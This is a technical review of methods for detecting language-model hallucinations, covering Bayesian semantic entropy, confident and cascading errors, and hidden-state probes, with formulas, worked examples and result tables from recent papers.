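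$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \psi(1 + K\alpha + N) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha + c_j}{K\alpha + N}\, \psi(\alpha + c_j + 1)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. With three possible meanings and $\alpha = 1$, two matching answers give an estimate of 0.78 nats and ten give 0.47, so the estimate falls as evidence of consistency grows.

The full method also uses token probabilities and estimates the number of meanings from 200 training questions. A meaning must be at least as probable as the distinct answers already seen that express it, combined, so one answer with a probability of 0.95 is enough to show that the entropy is low. The method also estimates its own uncertainty, so it can stop early on easy questions and draw more samples on hard ones. On average, it reached the same AUROC as the earlier estimators with 59% as many samples.

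With a fixed number of samples, the Bayesian estimate helped most when there were only two. These are AUROCs for two of the three models that Ciosek and colleagues tested:

| Model and questions | Counting, 2 samples | Bayesian, 2 samples | Counting, 5 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Google searches | 0.640 | 0.728 | 0.732 | 0.760 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trivia | 0.699 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.792 | 0.710 |
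| Mistral-Small-24B, Google searches | 0.647 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.780 | 0.731 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, trivia | 0.638 | 0.682 | 0.688 | 0.691 | 0.647 |

For the Llama model, the Bayesian estimate with two samples did almost as well as counting with five. P(True) beat the two-sample Bayesian estimate for the larger Mistral model on Google searches. The full method needs token probabilities, so it can't be used with Claude or the newest GPT models, and counting is still the practical choice for them.

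The grouping step compares each answer only with the first member of a group, which assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. An entailment model's judgments often violate this assumption. For example, the model might match "autumn 1998" with both "1998" and "1 October 1998" but not match those two with each other. The groups then depend on the order of the answers.

Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, let each answer belong partly to several groups. They score the similarity of every pair of answers by combining mutual entailment with the similarity of sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a sentence is about. From the resulting overlapping groups they derive weights $\lambda_i$ that sum to 1, each standing for one direction in which the answers' meanings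 vary. They then compute the Rényi entropy:

$$U_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i \lambda_i^{\alpha}$$

A higher $\alpha$ reduces the influence of stray answers, and $\alpha = 2$ worked best. This formula gives 0.78 nats instead of 0.90 when applied directly to the shares in the sotorasib example.

Partial membership beat strict grouping on all four question sets that Li and Du used. Embeddings alone did worst because they can place contradictory answers close together, as they probably would for two sentences that differ only in "G12C" and "G12D". The method's AUROC was much lower with three samples and levelled off only at around ten, so it does not reduce the amount of sampling needed.

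### Confident errors

All these estimators assume that a model's wrong answers vary. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for exceptions among questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts. They then put an irrelevant preamble before each question, either a child's request for help with a school project or a misspelt story about two students who only need to pass a test.

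Some of the answers became wrong. The team measured the model's certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and set the threshold for each measure at the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

That share alone is not evidence of a special kind of error, because any imperfect detector misses some errors. Better evidence is that some confident errors recurred when the preamble changed. When Simhi and colleagues measured certainty with semantic entropy, 7% to 27% of the questions with a confident error after at least one of the two preambles had one after both, compared with 3% to 11% for random sets of errors of the same size.

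The preambles were odd, so a follow-up, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural prompts, including a plain instruction to answer accurately and avoid speculation. Across four kinds of prompt, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got 4% to 14% of questions wrong after answering them correctly six times out of six. For example, Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for truthful answers.

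With the natural prompts, 9% to 43% of such errors were confident, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. For the instruction-tuned models, 15% to 31% were confident as measured by semantic entropy. The natural prompts caused errors on about 4% to 11% of the questions whose answers the models knew, so confident errors affected at most about 5% of those questions. In *HACK*, methods that withhold uncertain answers did well on average but poorly on confident errors, while probes lost less accuracy on them.

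Farquhar and colleagues had already limited their claim to confabulations. That fairly answers the objection about errors a model learned from its training data, but users still need another way to find those errors.

The reply fits the polar bear case less well, because a request for truthfulness is the kind of irrelevant detail that makes an answer arbitrary by the team's definition. Semantic entropy can miss such an error because every sample uses the same prompt. As a possible extension, the team suggests rephrasing the question, and the overlap figures give some reason to expect this would help. Of the questions that had a confident error after at least one preamble, fewer than three in ten had one after both, so a second wording would often have exposed the problem.

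### Errors that follow earlier errors

In a long answer, one error can lead to another. A model that invents a university for someone's biography may go on to invent a supervisor there. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured this effect in open-weight models, using Claude with web search to check each claim. The analysis of consecutive claims covered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims. In the largest of these models, 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, compared with 50% of those that followed an unsupported one. The ratio of the second rate to the first rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest, even though the larger models made fewer errors overall.

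Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on fabrications that directly followed another fabrication than on the first in a run. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. The later fabrications were also almost four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). Chakrabarti attributes the drop to the model's own text. After the first fabrication, the model continues fluently and its token entropy falls back within about one token, while its disagreement with a larger model takes several tokens to fade.

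However, the semantic entropy result does not test this explanation. Chakrabarti adapted the measure by sampling 25 fresh answers to the original prompt and classifying each as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neutral towards it. The score is the entropy over those three classes. The first error was not in the context when the model generated the fresh answers, so it cannot have made them more consistent.

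A simpler explanation is that the fresh answers often don't mention the later claims. If none of the 25 answers mentions the invented supervisor, all are neutral and the entropy is zero. Prompted SelfCheckGPT would count the same answers as not supporting the claim and give it the maximum score of 1, but it would do the same to a true detail that the model rarely mentions.

The comparison also covers only wrong claims. A detector's performance depends on how its scores for wrong claims compare with its scores for correct ones, and Chakrabarti leaves a direct comparison of detectors to later work. The explanation applies more directly to Farquhar and colleagues' long-text method, which gives the model the preceding text before each new answer. If that text already contains the invented university, the new answers may agree on a supervisor who fits it.

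## Probes that read hidden states

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. It can score a single answer without resampling, because the model already computed those states while writing the answer. However, training a probe requires labelled examples.

### Building a probe

Suppose a laboratory runs an open-weight model and wants to detect hallucinations in its short factual answers. The laboratory asks the model several thousand questions, keeps one answer to each, and labels each answer 0 if it is right and 1 if it is a hallucination. It then saves one hidden state per answer, such as the one at layer 25 for the answer's last token. Each training example consists of a hidden state, which is a list of a few thousand numbers, and its label.

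The usual classifier is logistic regression. If $h$ is the hidden state, the probe's estimate of the probability of hallucination is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. In a toy model with only three numbers per hidden state, take $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (0.6, -0.4, 1)$ and $b = -1$. The sum is 1.1, so the probe gives a probability of 0.75.

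Training looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2, \qquad \text{BCE}(y,p) = -y \log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The binary cross-entropy (BCE) is large when the probe assigns high probability to the wrong label. The second term, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand examples can fit coincidences in its training set. Training the probe does not change the language model.

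A probe's training labels determine which errors it can learn to catch. The labels can come from an answer key, from people, or from another model that searches the web. Which token's hidden state the probe reads depends on its purpose. The hidden state at the last token of an answer can reflect the whole answer. A probe can also read the last token of the question to estimate the risk of an error before the model writes anything. Scoring every token shows where in a long text the error lies.

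The best layer to probe varies. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared layers in three Qwen3 models and found that the best one was usually between the middle and the end of the model. For probes that read the finished answer, the median best layer was 19 of 28 in the smallest model and 57 of 64 in the largest.

### Early probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built SAPLMA, one of the first probes of this kind. They compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, mostly from tables. For example, a row of the chemistry table gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and they made the false version by swapping in a number from another row. They ran the statements through two models with about 7 billion parameters, OPT and Llama 2, and used a small neural network to classify the models' hidden states.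 Each time, they trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

Half the statements were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The probe's average accuracy was 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2. In OPT, layer 20 of 32 worked best, while the last layer gave 64%. Azaria and Mitchell had expected roughly this pattern, because early layers deal mostly with low-level features of the text and the last layer mostly with the next token. Showing OPT a few labelled examples and asking it to judge a statement gave only 54%, as did a classifier that read the statements through BERT, an older language model. The BERT result suggests that the wording alone did not reveal which statements were true.

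The models in the main experiment read ready-made statements, but a user wants to check text that a model has written. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2024), CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained probes on tasks where the output should follow a supplied text, such as summarising a document. On data like their training data, the probes detected hallucinations reliably and reached 95% of their peak performance by layer 4. Probes trained on errors that people had edited into the text did poorly at detecting models' own hallucinations.

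Labelling thousands of answers is expensive, and Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, found a way to avoid it. For each question, they saved a hidden state from the model's most likely answer, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the questions into high and low entropy at the threshold $\gamma$ that minimises

$$\sum_{H_j < \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j \geq \gamma} (H_j - \bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2$$

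where $H_j$ is the entropy for question $j$ and the bars mark the average of each group. A logistic regression then learned to predict the group from the hidden state. Once trained, it needs one answer, or none if it reads the last token of the question.

The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95. Some of the highest values probably arose because one biomedical question set contains many yes-or-no questions. Their answers have few possible meanings and so tend to have low entropy, which means a probe can score well by recognising the question type. This shortcut is a harder explanation to apply to another experiment, in which Kossen and colleagues added passages containing the answers to a set of trivia questions. The passages raised Llama 2's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's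 predictions also fell, although it was trained without such passages.

Probes trained to predict semantic entropy detected hallucinations about as well as probes trained on correctness when the questions resembled the training set, and better on new question sets. Sampling ten answers still worked better. Like semantic entropy itself, the probes also miss errors that a model makes consistently, because those errors are labeled "low entropy" in the training data.

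### Labelling long answers entity by entity

A page about a court case may contain dozens of names and dates, some right and some wrong, so a single label for the whole page is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) separately labelled each entity, such as a person, organisation, place, date, quantity or citation. An entity occupies particular tokens, so a probe can flag it as soon as the model writes it.

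The team started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new prompts cover specialised topics, biographies and landmark legal cases, and about 1,000 of them ask for references. After the models had answered, Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and marked it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The team counted an entity as hallucinated if it was not supported or impossible to verify. In one medical answer, Claude could not find a 2018 article that the model had credited to Sharma and Khan, although it found other papers by them on similar topics.

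The label covers a whole entity, but the error may lie in only part of it. If a text gives "born in 2002" for someone born in 2003, only the final digits are wrong. Training therefore combines two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} a_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s \in S} \text{BCE}\Bigl(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\Bigr)$$

The token-wise loss on the left runs over all tokens $T$. Each token takes the label of its entity, or 0 if it is outside any entity, and the weight $a_i$ is 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. The span-maximum loss on the right runs over the entities $S$ and uses only the highest-scoring token in each.

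Suppose the probe gives the tokens "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the label is "hallucinated". Before weighting, the token-wise loss is 4.0, almost all from the harmless tokens "in" and "20". The span-maximum loss is only 0.1, because one high score is enough. If the label were "supported", the same scores would give a span-maximum loss of 2.3, so every token in a correct entity must score low to keep this loss low. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, shifting the emphasis from the token-wise loss to the span-maximum loss. When the trained probe is used, an entity's score is the highest score among its tokens.

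The team trained two kinds of probe. A linear probe applies logistic regression to the hidden states near the end of the model. The other kind adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices inserted into the model's layers, so that the hidden states themselves adapt to the detection task. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | LongFact | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
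|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The training data contained no prompts from the medical or mathematical sets. Mathematical solutions have no entities to label, so the score for each solution was the probe's highest score anywhere in it. Asking the models directly whether sentences in their own long answers contained hallucinations worked much worse, and Obeso and colleagues report AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68.

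On LongFact, the probe with adapters detected 72% of hallucinated entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the correct ones. The linear probe detected 65% and semantic entropy 39%. In a text with 1,000 entities, 100 of them hallucinated, the probe with adapters would flag 72 hallucinations and 90 correct entities.

The table is somewhat unfair to semantic entropy. For long answers, Obeso and colleagues sampled ten continuations from the point just before each entity and measured how much their meanings varied. If that entity is the title of a researcher's paper, the continuations can name ten different real papers, and the entropy will be high. Farquhar and colleagues' method for long text should reduce this problem because it asks specific questions about each claim, but the comparison did not include it. The trivia test also included only questions that the model got right in all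 five attempts or wrong in all five, which removes borderline cases and probably raises every method's score.

### How good the labels are

The probe scores depend on Claude's labels. In one of the team's two main checks of those labels, a person looked up a random sample of 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84% of them. With so small a sample, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%.

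For the other check, the team had a model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual errors. Claude caught 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every span it picked out that contained an inserted error, so it missed only the errors it never picked out for checking. The team thinks real model output may be harder to label, since facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

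At these error rates, if a fifth of all entities were truly hallucinated, Claude would correctly label about 161 of every 1,000 entities as hallucinated and wrongly label another 126 as hallucinated. Measured against those labels, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only 0.78, well below the probe's 0.90. The gap may mean that hallucinated entities make up more than a fifth of the total, or that Claude labels real output more accurately than it did in the test. The probe may also have learned some of Claude's mistakes, such as flagging correct but obscure details that are hard to find online. Perplexity and semantic entropy could not have learned these mistakes, because they are not trained on Claude's labels.

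When Claude Opus 4 relabeled 224 test answers, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.94 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Labeling errors specific to Claude Sonnet 4 are therefore unlikely to explain the high scores, but the two Claude models may share many errors because they come from the same developer.

### The cost of adapters

A linear probe leaves the model's output unchanged. Adapters alter the hidden states from which the model computes its next token, so they can change what it writes. Obeso and colleagues added a second loss during training to limit this. One version rewards ordinary next-token prediction. The other penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the original ones. They measured the effects on Llama-3.1-8B:

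| Probe | AUROC on LongFact | Answers preferred to the original's | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.854 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| Adapters, no second loss | 0.894 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| Adapters, weak next-token loss | 0.894 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| Adapters, strong KL penalty | 0.890 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

GPT-4.1 judged which answers were better, and 50% means no difference from the original model. Most of the paper's headline results use the weak next-token loss, which clearly made the smaller model's answers worse. The strong KL penalty avoids this with almost no loss of AUROC, so it is the better choice for a model that must write and detect at the same time. A laboratory could also leave the writing model unchanged and run an adapted copy only on its finished text.

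Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model mid-answer and replacing the answer with an abstention whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On the short factual questions of SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The team considers this loss, which is close to the 52% in Yona and colleagues' simulation, too high for practical use.

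### Reading another model's text

The model whose hidden states a probe reads need not be the one that wrote the text. An open-weight model can process text from elsewhere and compute its own hidden states for every token. Obeso and colleagues tested every pairing of five open-weight models and found that the AUROC on another model's text was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on text from the probe's own model. In a similar test on trivia with Qwen3 and Gemma models, Mrykhin and Malykh found that the largest model was usually the best detector, whichever model had written the answer.

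This would let a scientist use an open model to check text from a commercial chatbot. But neither team tested text from a closed model, and the probes in Obeso and colleagues' experiment did worse on text from larger models. The larger model may state correct facts that the smaller one never learned, which would make it hard for a probe on the smaller model to distinguish those facts from inventions.

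These probes look for errors about the world. A summary can contradict its source paper while containing only real names and plausible numbers, and Obeso and colleagues did not design their method for that case. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes address it, but they need separate training data for each kind of task.

### Scoring claims, and reading attention

Checking only entities, such as names and dates, misses many errors. For example, "The drug raised blood pressure" contains no wrong name or date, but it is false if the drug lowered it. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025), by Han, Band and colleagues, instead applies linear probes to whole claims. These probes need only one sample of a long answer, unlike the method of Farquhar and colleagues, which generates 18 new answers for each claim.

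Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) also score claims in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, but their detector, an uncertainty head, uses attention weights and token probabilities instead of hidden states. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes when a layer updates the current one. For every token, the detector takes the attention to the two to five tokens just before it, from every layer, along with the log-probabilities of the top candidate tokens. A small transformer network processes these features, averages the result over the tokens of a claim and estimates whether the claim is false.

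The training data came from answers to prompts such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o split the answers into claims and judged each one after reasoning step by step, which cost about $100 for 3,300 prompts. The team describes no web search at this stage, so the labels seem to rest on what GPT-4o had learned in training. The team labelled the test data the same way.

The team compared detectors on Mistral 7B's biographies by the area under the precision-recall curve, for which a random ranking scores 0.29 here:

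| Detector | What it reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best untrained method | Token probabilities | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.54 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention to the prompt compared with the model's own text | 0.56 |
| Factoscope | Hidden states and token rankings | 0.61 |
| Uncertainty head | Attention and token probabilities | 0.66 |

The uncertainty head has around 10 million parameters, takes 40 megabytes of memory and adds about 5% to the running time. Trained only on biographies, it also performed best on most other subjects, such as films and inventions.

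To find out which features mattered, the team trained the same network on different inputs. On a validation set, the network scored 0.642 with attention and token probabilities together, and adding hidden states lowered this to 0.589. With hidden states alone, it scored 0.582. Networks that read hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the training data, while those that read attention could sometimes train for ten passes without overfitting. In MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), Shelmanov suggests that a detector based on hidden states tends to memorise which topics the model handles well instead of learning a general sign of confidence.

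That explanation is plausible for a flexible network with a large input and a few thousand training texts. It less clearly applies to Obeso and colleagues' linear probe, which has one weight for each number in a single hidden state and was trained on about 25,000 samples. None of these papers compares the two detectors on the same data, and the detectors' scores use different measures, so the results do not show which is better.

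### How much complexity a probe needs

Many newer detectors add layers, subspaces or learned combinations to the basic probe. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested whether these additions help. They used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets of paired examples, which supply prewritten factual and hallucinated responses for the model to read. They averaged the hidden states of the factual responses to get $\mu_0$ and those of the hallucinated responses to get $\mu_1$. They call the difference, $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, the mean shift. It is a single direction in the space of hidden states.

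They then fitted classifiers to different parts of the hidden states and averaged the results over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along $\delta$ alone | 0.834 |
| $\delta$ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Logistic regression on everything, no penalty | 0.928 |
| The same after removing $\delta$ | 0.499 |
| Logistic regression on everything, with L2 penalty | 0.952 |

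Removing one direction, $\delta$, out of about 4,000 lowers detection from 0.928 to chance. Lee and colleagues present this as direct evidence that the signal is a mean shift, but a logistic regression probe would collapse in the same way on any two groups of data, whether or not they had anything to do with hallucination. Removing $\delta$ makes the two groups' averages identical in the training data. The slope of the loss at $w = 0$ is proportional to the difference between those averages, so it becomes zero. Because the loss has no other minimum, the best-fitting probe has all its weights at zero and gives every response the same score.

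Position along $\delta$ alone reaches 0.834, so a single direction carries much of the signal. A neural network that could learn curved boundaries scored within 0.002 of penalised logistic regression in all nine combinations. The team also built twelve more complex designs, including some that track changes across layers, and none scored above 0.952. They built these to test particular ideas, so a different design could still do better.

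Directions other than $\delta$ can help even though the two groups have the same average along them. Suppose a change of topic moves hidden states along $\delta$ and also along another direction. A probe can use its reading of the second direction to subtract the effect of topic from the first. The classical solution, linear discriminant analysis, sets the weights to

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the hidden state vary together within each group. With about 4,000 numbers, $\Sigma$ has roughly 8 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate accurately from a few thousand examples. A version that shrinks the estimate towards a simpler matrix reached 0.920, about 73% of the way from 0.834 to 0.952. Lee and colleagues infer that most of the apparent complexity comes from the difficulty of estimating $\Sigma$, which a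 strong L2 penalty also eases.

The LayerMix method avoids the need to choose a layer by hand. It scores every layer by cross-validation, trains a penalised probe on each of the five best and averages their predictions. It reached 0.954, against 0.952 for the best single layer chosen with hindsight and 0.941 for the middle layer. The gain is small, but the procedure takes only about 35 seconds for 5,000 examples.

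These results hold for paired examples, but Lee and colleagues say they do not extend to free generation. In a pilot, they had a Qwen2.5 model write its own answers to 817 questions, and 370 of the answers were hallucinated. The direction $\delta$ from the paired examples gave an AUROC of 0.477 on these answers, no better than guessing. It was also almost perpendicular to the direction that separated the model's own right and wrong answers. Laboratories that want to check generated text therefore need to train their probes on it.

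More complex probe designs may also help more on answers that the models generate themselves. Mrykhin and Malykh used such answers to test a method that inserts a few trainable vectors into the model's input, as if they were extra tokens, and trains them together with the probe's weights. It beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. With Qwen3-32B, it raised the AUROC from 0.755 to 0.868 on trivia and from 0.737 to 0.838 on medical exam questions.

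Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline, because Mrykhin and Malykh used a penalty 1,000 times weaker for their linear probe than Lee and colleagues did. When Lee and colleagues tested both penalties on instruction-tuned models, the stronger one raised the AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957. That improvement is much smaller than the largest gains from the trainable vectors, so the weak penalty probably does not explain all of those gains. The vectors also take a lot of GPU time to train, at 85 minutes for an 8-billion-parameter model on trivia and about 27 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

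## What probes detect and where they fail

A probe with a high AUROC relies on some difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers. That difference may be information about whether an answer is true, or something correlated with truth, such as how often the subject appeared in the training text. A probe using either one can score well on a test where the model gets familiar subjects right and obscure ones wrong, but only information about truth helps it detect an error about a familiar subject.

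### Whether hidden states hold more than the output

The best-known case that they do comes from Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. The team ran four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ten datasets and let them answer at whatever length they liked. In a reply that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and goes on to praise the city, only "Hartford" decides whether the answer is right. The team had a language model pick out these exact answer tokens, then trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the last one. These are AUROCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the pronoun questions ask whom a "he" or "she" refers to:

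| Signal | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token score in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True), asked about the exact answer | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe's lead over token scores depends on the model. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia, it was only 0.83 to 0.79.

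In another experiment, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This made the models more accurate on all three tasks. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions that a model usually got wrong. The team infers that a model can encode the right answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one.

The largest gains overstate how well the probe chooses answers. One of the groups with these gains consists of questions where a single wrong answer made up at least half the samples and the right answer appeared at least once. Choosing the most common answer fails on these questions by definition, so almost any other method would do better. The overall gain is better evidence, but the probe was also trained on labelled answers, which may explain some of its advantage.

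In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used a simpler tool, a single direction much like Lee and colleagues' mean shift. For each of 50 multiple-choice questions, they subtracted the average hidden state after the wrong answers from the hidden state after the right one, then averaged these differences to get the direction. A candidate answer scores higher the further its hidden state lies along this direction. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, choosing the highest-scoring answer beat choosing the one with the highest log-probability by up to 32 percentage points on science and general-knowledge questions, and by 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA. When used to judge answers one at a time, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for log-probability.

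The team concludes that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's output uses, but the comparison favors the hidden states. The log-probability method scores the exact wording of each answer without showing the model the alternatives, so a right answer in unusual words can score lower than a wrong one even if the model would pick the right answer from a list.

In stricter comparisons, hidden states have only a small advantage over the model's visible output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) uses a task in which an ant moves about a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. Each wrong position is correct for some other path, so a classifier that sees only the proposed position scores exactly 0.5. On short paths, which the model could partly work out, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output 0.59. On long paths, the scores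 were 0.58 and 0.54. Hidden states can therefore contain information that the output lacks. But on ordinary model-generated answers, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat the probes.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a probe detected reasoning errors with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 to 0.78 for a detector that reads only the text. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved detection, so the hidden states held information that the text features lacked. The difference of 0.03 to 0.04 is much smaller than most of the gaps in the table above, which has no baseline trained on the text.

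### Truth or recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned. A model completing a sentence about Barack Obama's city of birth may answer Chicago, because Obama and Chicago often occur together in its training text. It would produce the correct answer, Honolulu, through the same process of recall. If the sentence is about an unknown person, Brenda Johnston, the model has nothing to recall and produces a plausible city.

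To separate these kinds of error, the team turned facts from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 unfinished sentences and had Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B complete them. They then ran each sentence again while blocking attention to the subject's name, so that later tokens could no longer draw on it. If $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the block, and $M$ is their average, the size of the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

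$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

A large value means that the answer depended heavily on the subject. Cheang and colleagues called an error "associated" if its value exceeded the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The team then measured how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers, by AUROC:

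| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

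Popularity, in the last row, is measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. It doesn't depend on the particular answer, yet it detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do. Much of a probe's success on such errors could therefore come from recognising obscure subjects.

The same division appeared when the team trained Llama to decline questions. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to such errors. It declined 28% of the questions that had led to associated errors, close to the 29.5% it declined among those it had answered correctly.

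The contrast is partly a result of how the team sorted the errors. They defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does, so these errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. The team found the same pattern when they corrupted the hidden states directly instead of blocking attention, which makes the similarity harder to dismiss.

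The best probe still scored 0.69 and 0.63 on associated errors, which is above chance and well above the scores from using the answer's probability. It used the final layer, although middle layers usually work better. The results support the paper's argument with its qualifier "mainly", but they do not show that hidden states contain no information about truth.

Orgad and colleagues' own data also suggest that probes, like semantic entropy, have trouble with consistent errors. They sorted trivia questions by how the model's 30 sampled answers to each one varied, then trained probes to tell each type of question from all the others. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer.

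Associated errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall but 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. A scientist might encounter such an error when the model attributes a side effect of one well-known drug to a related drug.

### Two routes to the same verdict

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tested which parts of the text a probe's prediction depends on. They trained a probe on the hidden states of answers such as one that correctly names Columbia as the capital of South Carolina and adds a sentence about the city. They then set the attention to the question's key words, here "capital" and "South Carolina", to zero in every layer up to the one the probe uses. They classed an answer as question-anchored if the probe's prediction changed and as answer-anchored if it stayed the same.

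They did this with 12 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets, then ran two more tests. In the first, they replaced the subject of the question with one from another question but kept the answer, so a correct answer became wrong. The probe's verdict changed far more often for question-anchored answers than for the rest. In the second, they removed the question and had the model read the answer alone. The probe's output shifted substantially for question-anchored answers and barely moved for the rest.

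Question-anchored answers were more accurate and concerned better-known subjects, which fits the recall account. When a model has learned about a subject, the probe's output depends on information passing from the question to the answer. For obscure subjects, the output depends on the answer itself, perhaps on how plausible it reads.

Luo and colleagues used the distinction to build better detectors. One trains a separate probe for each kind of answer and combines their estimates:

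$$p = \pi\, p_Q + (1 - \pi)\, p_A$$

Here $p_Q$ and $p_A$ come from the question-anchored and answer-anchored probes, and $\pi$ is a third probe's estimate that the answer is question-anchored. Another method adjusts the strength of attention from the answer to the question before the probe reads the hidden states. With Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, an ordinary probe had an AUROC of 0.776, the combined probes 0.812 and the adjusted-attention method 0.831. On a set of Google searches, the AUROCs were 0.702, 0.746 and 0.791, in the same order.

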